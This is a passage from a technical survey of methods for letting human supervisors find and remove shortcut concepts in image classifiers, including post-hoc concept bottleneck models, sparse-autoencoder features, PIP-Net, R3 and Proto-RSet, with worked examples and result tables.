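Automatic annotation has greatly reduced the work of labelling concepts. Labelling the CUB training photographs by hand takes about 364 hours, which a label-free CBM avoids. But the results on faces and shapes show that someone still has to check the labels, because class accuracy can't show whether they are right.

An expert could check the automatic labels for CUB's 112 concepts in only about 2.2 hours, by labelling 100 images per concept at 0.7 seconds per label, and then drop the concepts whose automatic labels were poor. This check might miss shortcuts, because a concept can have the right value for the wrong reason. Looking at five highlighted images per concept for 6 seconds each would add just under an hour.

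The work of identifying concepts grows quickly with the size of the vocabulary. Debole and colleagues report that the original evaluations of these methods used many more concepts, in some cases up to 10,000. Checking five images for each of 10,000 concepts would take 83 hours, five times as long as for a ProtoPNet with 2,000 prototypes. They suspect that long concept lists raise accuracy by letting more information through, even if the concepts are meaningless.

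*AnyBottle* (2026) tries to keep the list of concepts short. It compares the bottleneck with an ordinary network on the same backbone, finds images on which they disagree, and adds the concept that best explains the bottleneck's mistakes. On six image and two text datasets, it needed fewer concepts than other annotation-free methods, and its accuracy stayed close to the ordinary network's. A shorter list leaves fewer concepts to check, but a concept chosen to match an ordinary network may also reproduce that network's shortcuts.

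The cost has therefore fallen most where the vocabulary is short and the images resemble those that vision-language models were trained on. In specialist fields, much of the cost has moved from crowdworkers who label images to experts who check concepts and cost more per hour. Better annotators will reduce the number of wrong labels, but even if "water" is labeled perfectly, someone who knows the task, or a language model in their place, still has to decide whether water should count as evidence for a gull.

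## Why the methods are tied to certain architectures, 2022 to 2026

Someone who has decided that water should not count as evidence for a gull still has to make the model follow that decision. Correcting a whole concept is possible only if the model meets three requirements:

- It has a unit for water that the supervisor can recognise.
- The evidence from water reaches the prediction only through that unit.
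- An algorithm can change the unit or a layer that uses it.

An ordinary network meets only the third requirement. Further training can change all its parameters, but single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so the network may have no unit for water. A probe trained on the network's features can give a recognisable score for water, but the network does not use that score to make its prediction. Knab and colleagues write the second requirement as y ⊥ x | c, which means that, given the concept scores c, the image x adds nothing to the prediction y.

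Pixel masks work on ordinary networks because pixels are the networks' only input. Since 2022, researchers have looked for ways to let people correct whole concepts in them too.

### Post-hoc concept bottleneck models

Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, turned trained networks into CBMs without changing the backbone:

1. For each concept, collect about 50 images that show it and 50 that don't, and run them through the backbone. Fit a linear boundary between the two sets of features. The concept vector cᵢ is perpendicular to this boundary. If the backbone is CLIP, its text encoder can produce the vector from a phrase instead, without any images.
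2. Project the features f(x) of each training image onto the concept vectors. The score for concept i is (f(x) · cᵢ)/‖cᵢ‖².
3. Train a linear final layer on these scores, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero.
4. If the concepts are not enough for the task, keep everything so far fixed and train a second linear layer directly on f(x). Its output, the residual part, is added to the class scores.

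The concept images can come from a different dataset, so the training images don't need concept labels. On CUB, an ordinary CBM needed about 20 times as many concept labels to reach similar accuracy.

To reject a concept for a class, the supervisor prunes it by setting its weight to zero. The remaining weights can then be scaled up to keep the total weight the same. In an invented example, the backbone produces the features (2, 3) for a photograph of a gull at sea and (2, 0) for one of a gull in a car park. The concept vectors are (1, 0) for "beak" and (0, 2) for "water". The beak score is 2 in both photographs, and the water score is (3 × 2)/2² = 1.5 at sea and 0 in the car park. For the class "gull", beak has a weight of 1 and water a weight of 2. The class "pigeon" scores 4 in both photographs.

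| Model | "Gull" score, at sea | "Gull" score, car park |
|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 5 | 2 |
| Water pruned | 2 | 2 |
| Water pruned, beak weight scaled up to 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Same edit, plus a residual part that adds the second feature | 9 | 6 |

Pruning alone makes the two scores equal, but the model now misclassifies both gulls. Scaling up the beak's weight corrects this. In the last row, water still adds 3 to the score at sea because the residual part bypasses the concepts.

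### Editing experiments

Yuksekgonul and colleagues first tested edits with a known confounder in ten scenarios from MetaShift. In one, every training photograph of a table also showed a dog, but the test photographs showed tables with a cat. Pruning the confounding concept from the affected class, such as "dog" from "table", raised average accuracy from 65.6% to 68.6%. Scaling up the remaining weights as well raised it to 75.0%. Fine-tuning on images from the test setting reached 85.9%, so pruning with scaling achieved almost half of that gain without using any images. The gain from pruning with scaling ranged from zero in two scenarios to 22 percentage points in another, and pruning alone lowered accuracy in three.

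In the second experiment, 30 machine learning practitioners and researchers chose which concepts to prune. For each of nine scenarios, they saw the classes, the name of the affected class, and the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for that class. They did not learn how accurate the model was until the end. On average, they pruned 3.65 concepts in 34 seconds per scenario, so all nine took about five minutes.

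| Accuracy on the affected class | Concepts only | With residual part |
|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 62.0% | 64.2% |
| Random pruning | 60.4% | 62.2% |
| Pruning by participants | 71.9% | 73.6% |
| Pruning guided by test accuracy | 74.0% | 76.6% |
| Fine-tuning on the test setting | 82.4% | 85.6% |

Each of the 30 participants improved the models on average, and eight did so in every scenario. They did nearly as well as a program that could see the test results, which is good evidence that names and weights are enough to find an obvious confounder. But the task was easier than real debugging, because participants knew which class had the problem and needed little expertise to reject "cat" as a sign of a keyboard. The gap between pruning and fine-tuning shows that removing a concept doesn't teach the model what to use in its place.

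### What the residual part recovers and what it hides

The residual part recovers most of the accuracy that a limited list of concepts loses:

| Dataset and measure | Original network | Concepts only | With residual part |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, everyday objects (accuracy) | 70.1% | 52.0% | 68.0% |
| CUB (accuracy) | 61.2% | 58.8% | 61.0% |
| HAM10000, skin lesions (AUROC) | 0.963 | 0.947 | 0.962 |
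| ISIC (AUROC) | 0.821 | 0.736 | 0.801 |

A better list of concepts also helps. With concept vectors from CLIP's text encoder, accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 60.0% without the residual part and 69.1% with it.

In the experiment with known confounders, editing raised accuracy by 9.3 percentage points in models without a residual part but by only 5.8 points in models with one. Yuksekgonul and colleagues suggest that the residual part still contained information about the confounder. In the user study, the gains were almost equal, at 9.9 and 9.4 points. That study used different scenarios and took its concepts from CLIP, so the residual parts may have had less information to add. The two experiments therefore show that a confounder can still affect predictions through the residual part after editing, but not how often this happens.

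Yuksekgonul and colleagues also compared predictions on CIFAR images with and without the residual part. The residual part mostly changed predictions that the concept part had made with low confidence, and the changes corrected mistakes. This suggests that the residual part helps accuracy, but it does not rule out shortcuts, which can also correct mistakes when the test images contain the same confounders as the training images.

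Larger residual parts can make corrections useless. In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) trained models on CUB with only 22 of the 112 concepts. Adding 20 unnamed units raised species accuracy to 68.2%, compared with 47.9% for a hard CBM. With 500 units and no special training, correcting the concepts left accuracy almost unchanged.

Their remedy has two parts. The first is to model how concepts and unnamed units vary together, so that correcting a concept also shifts the units related to it. With one concept and one unnamed unit, the unit's score moves by

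(covariance / variance of the concept) × change in the concept's score

If the variance is 1 and the covariance is 0.5, raising the score for "webbed feet" by 4 raises the unnamed unit's score by 2. The second part is a loss like the one Espinosa Zarlenga proposed, which penalises wrong predictions after the program has corrected all the concepts. Models trained with this loss responded strongly to corrections with either 20 or 500 unnamed units.

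This repairs interventions on single images, but a supervisor still cannot reject water if it affects only the unnamed units.

### Changing the activations of an ordinary network

Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, kept the original network and used a probe to decide how to change its internal activations. An intervention on one image works as follows:

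1. Train a probe q to predict the concepts from the activations z of an intermediate layer. This needs a small set of images with concept labels.
2. When a supervisor enters the concept values c′, search for new activations z′ that minimise λ L_C(q(z′), c′) + d(z, z′). The first term makes the probe's output match the supervisor's values, and the second keeps the new activations close to the old ones.
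3. Run the rest of the network on z′ to get a new prediction.

This lets a user change a probe's output, but the prediction changes only if the network uses the same information. Suppose a probe detects "webbed feet" from one activation, while the later layers use only another activation that responds to water. Entering "webbed feet" then changes the first activation but not the prediction.

Something like this may have happened with chest X-rays. Networks trained without concepts did not respond to corrections, and Laguna and colleagues suggest that these networks did not rely strongly on the concepts. After the researchers fine-tuned the later layers to predict the right class from corrected activations, corrections helped more than they did in a CBM. Even before any corrections, the fine-tuned network had a slightly higher AUROC (0.808) than the original network (0.789) and the CBM (0.765).

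The X-ray task makes corrections look unusually powerful. The network had to predict whether a report contained no finding, and the concepts were the other labels from the same report, most of which are findings. The correct concept values therefore almost determine the answer, which also makes it more striking that the original networks did not use them.

The method needs few concept labels. On synthetic data, interventions still had a clear effect when the labelled set was only 0.5% of its original size. Post-hoc CBMs did worse when the concepts were incomplete. On synthetic data, entering correct concept values made their predictions less accurate, and adding a residual part did not fix this.

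The main limit for debugging is that each correction applies to one image. Fine-tuning makes the network use the concepts more, but water can still influence the prediction through other routes.

### Finding concepts with sparse autoencoders

The methods so far start with a list of concepts, so they can miss a confounder that nobody thought of. A sparse autoencoder instead looks for recognisable units in a trained network's activations. It turns each activation vector a into a much longer list of feature values h, most of them zero, and then reconstructs a from that list. Training minimises

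‖reconstruction − a‖² + λ Σ|hⱼ|

The second term keeps most features at zero, so only a few can describe each image. A neuron that responds to both water and blue cars may then split into two features. Many features match human concepts, though this is not guaranteed.

Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, used such features to build CBMs without choosing concepts in advance. They trained an autoencoder on CLIP's features for a large collection of web images. They automatically named each autoencoder feature after the word, out of 20,000 common English words, whose CLIP text embedding was closest to the vector that the feature contributes to the reconstruction. They then trained a sparse linear layer on the features for each classification task. On ImageNet, this reached 79.5% accuracy, compared with 80.2% for a linear layer on the original CLIP features.

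Automatic names can mislead a supervisor. When the researchers removed "bridge" from the vocabulary, the program named two bridge features "prague" and "lisbon". In a user study, people found a feature less consistent when its vector was far from that of any word. A supervisor should therefore look at the images that activate a feature before rejecting it.

Rao and colleagues tested corrections on a version of Waterbirds whose training images showed every landbird on land and every waterbird on water. The model used only five concepts per class, and the researchers kept either the concepts that described birds or the others.

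| Test images | All concepts | Bird concepts only | No bird concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 98.6% | 96.8% | 95.0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 93.3% | 91.4% | 85.8% |
| Landbirds on water | 71.3% | 86.6% | 28.5% |
| Waterbirds on land | 57.5% | 71.3% | 28.8% |
| All | 82.8% | 89.4% | 60.8% |

Keeping only bird concepts raised worst-group accuracy by 13.8 percentage points, to 71.3%, and lowered accuracy on the familiar combinations by less than 2 points. Many waterbirds are still misclassified, perhaps because some "bird" features respond to the background.

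Retraining after removing concepts can matter when the model uses few of them. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) reports that removing concepts on Waterbirds without retraining left classifiers badly calibrated, meaning their predicted probabilities did not match how often they were right. Retraining a linear CBM on bird concepts alone raised accuracy on the two worst groups by about 13 percentage points each.

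Researchers can also switch features off inside a network without adding a bottleneck. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on individual layers of CLIP, expanding 768 activations into 49,152 features. They then switched off features that were more active on images with a known confounder. At the best layers, worst-group accuracy rose from 77.8% to 81.1% on a CelebA task with blond hair as the confounder, but only from 22.4% to 24.6% on Waterbirds. Allowing the other groups to lose up to 4 points on validation images raised the Waterbirds figure to 36.6%, which is still poor.

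The method worked better against misleading text. Writing "tiger" on a photograph can make CLIP classify it as a tiger. Switching off 495 features, about 1% of the total, raised accuracy on three sets of such images from 54–66% to 67–79% and reduced ordinary ImageNet accuracy by 0.7 points. Text may be easier to remove than water because it is a distinct pattern, while backgrounds are spread over many features. The larger problem for debugging is that Joseph and colleagues needed images labelled with the confounder to choose the features, so the experiment didn't test whether a supervisor could find those features.

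*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) addresses that problem more directly. It traces which features lead to a prediction and found, for example, that a network used graffiti as evidence for "freight car". In seven ImageNet classes already known to have confounders, it recovered the important ones, and suppressing these reduced the network's reliance on them with little loss of accuracy. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) proposes an automatic search instead. The search flags a concept if its best-matching captions share a background but mention different birds, and then sets the concept's coefficient to zero.

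### What each method needs

Some methods avoid retraining but still depend on a particular design. *Editable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) estimates how a CBM's parameters would differ if training had left out a concept. Proto-RSet, by Donnelly and colleagues, needs a part-prototype network with a linear final layer. CBDebug, by contrast, retrains a model after a supervisor rejects concepts. Enouen and Galhotra, who developed it, tested it on PIP-Net and post-hoc CBMs.

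| Method | Architecture | What a correction requires |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | Any differentiable network | Pixel masks and retraining |
| CAIPI | Any classifier | Marked image parts and retraining |
| IAIA-BL | Part-prototype network | Pixel masks and retraining |
| ProtoPDebug | Part-prototype network with trainable prototypes | Cut-outs and retraining |
| Proto-RSet | Part-prototype network with a linear final layer | Judgements on prototypes |
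| Intervention | CBM | Right concept values for one image |
| Editable CBMs | CBM | Concept to remove and labelled training data |
| CBDebug | PIP-Net or post-hoc CBM | Rejected concepts, training images and retraining |
| Pruning a post-hoc CBM | Any backbone with accessible features | Rejected concepts and access to the final layer |
| Changing activations | Any network with accessible activations | Right concept values for one image and a trained probe |
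| Discover-then-Name | CLIP | Rejected features and access to the final layer |
| Switching off features | CLIP's vision transformer | Access to internal layers and a trained autoencoder |

ProtoPDebug is an example of a method that cannot be applied unchanged to another architecture. Its forgetting loss lowers the activation of prototypes on forbidden cut-outs by changing the prototypes and the backbone. In a post-hoc CBM, the backbone and the concept vectors are fixed, and only the final layer can change. Because that layer's weights don't affect concept activations, the activation of "water" on a cut-out of water would stay the same throughout training. The forgetting loss would therefore be constant and have no effect on the model.

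Using these methods depends as much on access to the model as on its architecture. If a hospital can only send images to a company's classifier and receive diagnoses, it can't use any of the methods in the table, even if the classifier is a CBM. The company would also have to provide a way to change the classifier.

### Building inspectable models or converting existing ones

The main advantage of conversion is that it works with networks too large for most groups to retrain. Laguna and colleagues applied their method to the backbone of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, but lacked the resources to train a CBM of that size. Conversion also loses little accuracy when the backbone already represents the relevant concepts, as Rao and colleagues' ImageNet result shows.

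The main weakness of adding a concept layer to a trained backbone is that the backbone stays fixed. If the backbone's features for webbed feet and water always rise and fall together, no change to the final layer can keep one and reject the other. The backbone may also lack the right concept. Yuksekgonul and colleagues note that CLIP is unreliable for specialist concepts such as "blue-whitish veil", a sign of melanoma. Training an inspectable model from the start can change the features themselves, but it requires more data and computing, and leakage in CBMs shows that it doesn't guarantee clean concepts either.

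Neither approach gives the best worst-group accuracy when the confounder is already known. *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) reports 72.0% on Waterbirds for its own concept-based model and 65.1% for the best earlier concept-based model in its comparison. Two methods that train ordinary networks to do well on every group reached 86.0% and 92.9%. Someone who can label the background of each image may therefore get better results by using those labels than by editing concepts.

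Concepts are more useful for discovering a confounder, which can then be corrected in the training data. *Mind the Tail* (2026) uses concepts to select a varied set of training images. On Waterbirds, 18.8% of the images it selected broke the usual link between bird and background, compared with less than 10% for other selection methods. Selection by concepts also gave higher worst-group accuracy than random selection, which reached 52.3%, or 63.7% with the same mix of groups. This approach places no requirements on the final classifier, which can be an ordinary network.

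For everyday photographs, converting an existing network is the sensible first step because edits take seconds and are easy to undo. Leaving out the residual part lowers accuracy but ensures that a rejected concept cannot bypass the bottleneck directly. Building a model from scratch makes more sense when the backbone mixes the confounder with genuine features or cannot recognise the concepts that experts use, which is more likely with medical images.

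## Editing prototype networks faster, 2023 to 2026

A supervisor who uses ProtoPDebug has to wait for the network to retrain after each round of corrections, a delay that Donnelly and colleagues call the interaction bottleneck. Debugging this way also takes two kinds of expert, because a doctor who can judge a prototype usually can't set up a training run. Since 2023, researchers have tried to shorten the process by switching prototypes off without retraining, by training a model to judge prototypes as people would, and by computing many alternative final layers in advance.

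### How PIP-Net scores an image

Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues (2023), in *PIP-Net*, designed a part-prototype network with fewer prototypes than ProtoPNet and a simpler final layer. It classifies an image as follows:

1. The backbone turns the image into a grid of vectors. Each vector has one value per prototype, and these values add up to 1. A value is the probability that this part of the image shows that prototype.
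2. As in ProtoPNet, max-pooling gives each prototype one activation, which here lies between 0 (absent) and 1 (present).
3. The final layer computes the class scores as in ProtoPNet, except that no weight is negative and over 99% are zero on bird photographs. A prototype can therefore only add evidence, and only for a few classes.

If an image contains none of the prototypes that have a weight, every class scores zero and the model abstains.

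Training creates the prototypes before it uses any class labels. The program makes two altered copies of each image, which people would still recognise as similar, and minimises

−(1/HW) Σ log(z′ · z″)

where z′ and z″ are the vectors for the same part of the image in the two copies, and HW is the number of parts. The loss is zero when both vectors put all their probability on the same prototype. Since the network could achieve this by using one prototype for everything, another term penalises prototypes that appear nowhere in a batch of images. Training with class labels then sets the final layer's weights and adjusts the prototypes.

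ProtoPNet learns similar representations for parts of images from the same class even if the parts look different. This is one reason people often find that its matches don't look alike. Nauta and colleagues measured how often a prototype's ten best matches in CUB test photographs showed the same body part. The average was 93% for their best version of PIP-Net and 46% for ProtoPNet. Part of the difference comes from a newer backbone, since PIP-Net reached only 65% with the older type that ProtoPNet used.

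The best network identified 84.3% of the birds with 495 prototypes, compared with 79.2% for a ProtoPNet with 2,000. At 30 seconds per prototype, a supervisor could check all 495 in about 4 hours, while checking 2,000 would take about 17.

### Switching off prototypes in medical images

In *Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net*, Nauta, Hegeman and colleagues (2023) trained PIP-Net on four medical tasks. The hip and ankle X-rays came from a Dutch hospital and the other images from public collections.

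| Task | Accuracy | Prototypes in use | Prototypes found per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions (ISIC), malignant or benign | 94.1% | 119 | 13.8 |
| Bone X-rays (MURA), abnormal or normal | 82.1% | 75 | 7.6 |
| Hip X-rays, fracture or no fracture | 94.0% | 99 | 7.4 |
| Ankle X-rays, fracture or no fracture | 77.3% | 29 | 2.5 |

The researchers found errors in the data by inspecting the prototypes. One hip prototype responded to text in the corner of a few X-rays. An ankle prototype responded to casts and splints, which appear only in follow-up images that the researchers had meant to exclude. They recommend deleting such images so that the model cannot use casts as a shortcut for recognising fractures.

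The skin images contain a known confounder. About half of the benign lesions appear next to a coloured calibration chart, and none of the malignant ones do. Nauta and colleagues used existing masks of the charts to find the prototypes that responded to the charts. They found 43, counting a prototype if at least 20% of the patches in which it appeared overlapped with a chart. They set the weights of these prototypes to zero without any retraining and tested the result on malignant images with a chart pasted in.

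| Test images | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| All original images | 94.1% | 93.5% |
| Benign, with a chart | 100% | 99.9% |
| Malignant, original | 67.0% | 69.3% |
| Malignant, with a chart pasted in | 9.1% | 65.7% |

The original network would have missed nine out of ten cancers photographed next to a chart, and switching off the prototypes removed almost all of this effect.

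The scores for two images show why this worked without retraining. A malignant lesion with a pasted chart originally scored 271.7 for "benign" and 48.1 for "malignant". The correction reduced its "benign" score to 0.2 and left its "malignant" score unchanged. For a benign lesion with a chart, the "benign" score fell from 184.5 to 48.5, but the network still classified it as benign because its "malignant" score was zero. The network had learned signs of a benign lesion besides the chart.

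Of the hip network's 42 prototypes for fractures, 20 responded only to one type of X-ray, which the hospital takes in the emergency room when a patient cannot move. Immobile patients often have a broken hip, so the network could use the type of X-ray to predict a fracture without detecting one. When the researchers switched these prototypes off, the network gave a score of zero to both classes for about half of the X-rays of this type, because it had not learned enough other signs. Abstaining is safer than diagnosing a fracture from the patient's position, but it leaves the hospital without a prediction. Nauta and colleagues suggested retraining the final layer after such a correction, and CBDebug later combined PIP-Net with retraining.

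In the skin experiment, masks identified the prototypes, so the experiment did not test whether doctors can find them. Nauta and colleagues argue that a person could find them by hand because there are only 119. Geerdink (2025), who worked on the hip study, described an interface for using PIP-Net on hip fractures and noted that its practical value in a hospital was still unexplored.

PIP-Net also does not work on every medical task, and switching off prototypes can't help when the network has not learned the task. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025) reports that on chest X-rays with 14 labels, a trained PIP-Net gave meaningful predictions for only two, "no finding" (AUROC 0.84) and "support devices" (AUROC 0.61).

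### Training a model to judge prototypes

Even when corrections take no time, someone has to look at the prototypes. In *Improving Prototypical Visual Explanations with Reward Reweighing, Reselection, and Retraining*, Li, Netzorg and colleagues (2024) collected a small number of human ratings and trained a separate reward model to predict them. Their method, R3, uses the predicted ratings to correct a ProtoPNet.

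Mechanical Turk workers rated 700 combinations of a bird photograph and a prototype's highlighted area. The scale ran from 1, for an area completely off the bird, to 5, for one almost completely on it. Raters could add or subtract a point depending on how characteristic the body part was. Six people rated each combination, and the researchers averaged their ratings.

They used 500 of the averaged ratings for training. By comparing these with each other and leaving out pairs with similar ratings, they obtained about 49,000 pairs. The reward model gives each combination a reward r between 0 and 1, and training adjusts it so that

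P(A rated above B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

is high when people preferred A. On pairs made from the other 200 ratings, the model picked the preferred one 90.1% of the time.

R3 then corrects the ProtoPNet in three steps:

1. **Reweighing** moves prototypes with a low average reward towards better image parts. It maximises Σ rᵢ/(100dᵢ² + 1), where rᵢ is the prototype's reward on training image i and dᵢ² is its squared distance to the closest part of that image. If a prototype matches a wing in some photographs and water in others, moving it towards the wings increases the sum more.
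2. **Reselection** replaces the worst prototypes. One that matches only water has nothing better nearby to move towards, so the program tries random parts of training images from the same class until it finds one with a high enough average reward. It also replaces duplicates.
3. **Retraining** uses ProtoPNet's original loss to adapt the backbone and the final layer to the new prototypes.

The table gives the accuracy of six networks combined, and the average reward and activation precision of the individual networks.

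| Stage | Accuracy | Reward | Activation precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ProtoPNets | 82.9% | 0.47 | 73% |
| After reweighing and reselection | 70.5% | 0.58 | 86% |
| After retraining | 84.4% | 0.60 | 87% |

Five of the six networks gained 0.8 to 2.0 percentage points in accuracy, and the sixth lost 0.3 points. The rise in activation precision is better evidence than the rise in reward, because R3 optimises the reward directly.

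The six networks had 11,000 prototypes in total, so judging five images for each would have taken 55,000 answers. Li and colleagues collected 4,200 individual ratings instead. However, this reduction depends on a good reward model. With only 100 averaged ratings, the combined accuracy after R3 was 77.7%, well below that of the uncorrected networks. R3 began to help at about 300 averaged ratings.

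R3 learns a general preference for areas on the bird, so users can't use it to give a specific instruction such as "ignore the red tag on the leg". The researchers tested it on ordinary CUB photographs, so we don't know how much better the corrected networks would do on unfamiliar backgrounds. Retraining with ProtoPNet's original loss could make the network rely on a strong confounder again.

Li and colleagues also note that their ratings covered one photograph at a time. A prototype that matches a head in one image and a tail in another could therefore receive a high reward. The reward model may also give low rewards to useful features, such as texture or contrast, that look wrong to people.

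### Computing many final layers in advance

Donnelly and colleagues avoid retraining by preparing alternative models before the supervisor starts editing. Their method, Proto-RSet, relies on the fact that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. The set of all models whose loss is below some limit is called the Rashomon set.

Finding this set for a whole neural network is not feasible, so Proto-RSet looks only at the final layer:

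1. Train a ProtoPNet, then fix its backbone and prototypes. Only the final layer's weights w can still change, and each prototype may support only its own class.
2. Find the weights w* that give the lowest loss ℓ(w*) on the training images. With fixed activations, this is an ordinary logistic regression, and gradient descent can solve it reliably.
3. Set the highest acceptable loss, θ. In most experiments, θ was 1.1 times ℓ(w*).
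4. Approximate the loss of other weights by ℓ(w*) + ½ (w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*). The matrix H contains the second derivatives of the loss at w*, which describe how quickly the loss rises in each direction. The approximation has no first-order term because the slope is zero at the minimum.

The acceptable weights are then those for which

(w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*) / (2(θ − ℓ(w*))) ≤ 1

They form an ellipsoid centred on w*. With two weights, it is an ellipse, long in the directions where the loss rises slowly. Allowing each prototype to support only one class keeps the calculation manageable by reducing H from 160 billion entries to 4 million for 2,000 prototypes and 200 classes.

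A final layer ignores prototype j if wⱼ = 0. The weights that meet this condition form a hyperplane, a flat slice through the space of all weights. If the hyperplane cuts the ellipsoid, every point in the intersection is a final layer that ignores the prototype and still has an acceptable loss. The intersection is also an ellipsoid, so the supervisor can remove another prototype in the same way. If the hyperplane misses the ellipsoid, Proto-RSet does not allow the removal.

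A supervisor can also set a minimum weight for a prototype. The remaining region is then no longer an ellipsoid, which makes further edits harder, so Proto-RSet applies these minimums after all removals.

### One accepted and one refused removal

In an invented network, the class "gull" has two prototypes, a beak with a weight of 2 and water with a weight of 1. All other weights stay the same. The lowest loss is 0.50, so the limit is 1.1 × 0.50 = 0.55. The matrix H has 0.12 on its diagonal and 0.06 elsewhere. If the beak's weight changes by a and the water's by b, the loss is therefore

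0.50 + 0.06 (a² + ab + b²)

To remove water, b must be −1. The loss is then lowest at a = 0.5, which raises the beak's weight to 2.5. To remove the beak, a must be −2, and the loss is then lowest when water's weight rises by 1.

| Edit | Beak | Water | Loss | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 | 0.500 | Yes |
| Set water to zero, change nothing else | 2 | 0 | 0.560 | No |
| Remove water and adjust the beak | 2.5 | 0 | 0.545 | Yes |
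| Remove the beak and adjust water | 0 | 2 | 0.680 | No |

Proto-RSet allows removing water but not the beak. As the second row shows, switching water off without adjusting the other weights would exceed the limit.

Donnelly and colleagues tested the method on birds, cars and dogs, using six backbones for each. Preparing the ellipsoid took less than 20 minutes in all 18 cases, and each removal took no more than a few seconds. Accuracy stayed about the same when they removed up to 100 random prototypes. Deleting the prototypes and refitting the remaining weights from scratch also preserved accuracy, but was far slower. The main advantages of the ellipsoid are therefore that it is fast and that it shows when a removal would hurt accuracy.

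### Laypeople removing coloured squares

For their user study, Donnelly and colleagues added a coloured square to every training photograph of 100 CUB species, with a different shade for each species. They left the other 100 species and all the validation photographs unchanged. The ProtoPNet trained on these photographs had 1,509 prototypes, and they identified 27 that clearly showed only a square.

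The researchers recruited laypeople online and asked them to remove every prototype that focused entirely on a square. They excluded 20 of the 51 people who finished, because these participants had found no more than two of the 27 prototypes or had removed more than two from photographs without squares. The remaining 31 removed an average of 80.8 prototypes in sessions averaging 33.6 minutes.

The researchers then applied each participant's removals with other methods. The table gives averages and standard deviations.

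| Method | Computing time (minutes) | Change in validation accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Proto-RSet | 2.1 ± 1.3 | −0.5 ± 0.7 |
| ProtoPDebug | 93.7 ± 52.4 | +0.8 ± 10.4 |
| Weights set to zero | 0.0 | −6.4 ± 2.9 |
| Weights set to zero, final layer retrained | 8.4 ± 0.2 | −0.6 ± 0.6 |

Proto-RSet needed about one forty-fifth of ProtoPDebug's computing time, but it saves proportionally less time on the whole task because participants spent about 31.5 minutes of each session looking at prototypes and choosing what to remove. With a single 93.7-minute ProtoPDebug run, the task would take about 125 minutes, almost four times as long as a session with Proto-RSet. Retraining only the final layer would bring the total to about 40 minutes, with almost the same accuracy. The gap would grow if the supervisor wanted to see the result after every few removals, which only Proto-RSet makes practical.

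Another drawback of retraining the final layer is that it only penalizes the use of rejected prototypes, so they can keep some of their weight, whereas Proto-RSet sets it to exactly zero. ProtoPDebug can't guarantee removal either. For one participant who had found all 27 prototypes, the network corrected by ProtoPDebug still had 21 prototypes that focused on squares (6.3% of its total). Proto-RSet's network had 7 (0.5%), and the participant could have removed those too.

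ProtoPDebug's results varied too widely for its average gain of 0.8 points to mean much. The standard deviation was 10.4, with some networks becoming much better and others much worse. Proto-RSet was more predictable, but it did not make the network more accurate. This is disappointing because the validation photographs had no squares, so a network that stopped relying on squares could have improved. One likely reason is that Proto-RSet can only redistribute weight among existing prototypes. If training with the squares kept the backbone from learning the features that distinguish two species, a new final layer can't add them.

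The participants removed about three times as many prototypes as the researchers considered clearly confounded. Some of the extra prototypes may have mixed a square with part of a bird, but some removals were mistakes. The researchers also had to exclude two in five people, even though the confounder was obvious, so the results come from fairly careful supervisors.

### Skin lesions and a refusal

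Donnelly and colleagues also edited a network that sorts skin images from HAM10000 into seven types of lesion. They judged that 10 of its 21 prototypes either missed the lesion or duplicated another prototype. Proto-RSet let them remove nine, leaving 12, and test accuracy rose from 70.4% to 71.0%.

Proto-RSet did not allow the removal of the tenth prototype, which seemed to show a confounder. To check the warning that removing it would greatly reduce accuracy, the researchers deleted it by hand and repeated the other removals. Accuracy fell to 57.9%, so the warning was correct.

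The program then picked 25 random parts of training images as additional prototypes, and the researchers rejected nine for showing mainly background. This time, they could remove all ten of the original prototypes they had objected to. The final network had 27 prototypes and the same accuracy as the original.

A refusal may therefore just mean that the network doesn't have a good substitute for the prototype yet. Adding prototypes is a better response than keeping a suspicious one or deleting it anyway, although someone has to inspect the new ones. The researchers made these judgements without medical expertise, so a dermatologist might have chosen differently.

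### What the loss limit guarantees

Proto-RSet's guarantee covers the loss on the training images, which may contain the confounder. Suppose that in the invented network, nearly all training photographs of gulls show water, and the best weights are 1 for the beak and 2 for water. With H unchanged, Proto-RSet now allows the user to remove the beak but not water, because removing water would raise the loss to 0.68. Proto-RSet is therefore more likely to keep a shortcut the more useful it is on the training images.

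Donnelly and colleagues allowed for this in their user study by raising the limit from 1.1 to 1.2 times the lowest loss, because they knew the training images were confounded. In the reversed example, however, removing water would require a limit of at least 1.36, which a supervisor would not know in advance. A looser limit also admits final layers that are worse for other reasons. A more direct solution would be to compute the loss on images without the confounder, if the supervisor has any.

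An accepted removal can also do harm. When the supervisor removes the beak in the reversed example, the weight of water rises from 2 to 2.5, so the network relies more on the shortcut. Such shifts can be large in real networks. In one of the researchers' examples, removing a prototype of the least auklet, a seabird, raised the weight of another from 5.0 to 9.0. A supervisor should therefore check which prototypes gained weight after each edit.

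The guarantee is also approximate, because the true loss is not exactly quadratic and the formula becomes less reliable far from w*. The only exact part is that a removed prototype has zero weight. The network may still use the confounder, since another prototype may respond to a mixture of wing and water.

### Varying more than the final layer

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that changing only the final layer explores too few alternatives. A faulty concept detector affects every alternative that shares it. The researchers instead train ten CBMs together on one fixed backbone, adding a small set of trainable parameters for each. The loss keeps the least accurate model close to the best in accuracy and rewards differences in the models' concept predictions.

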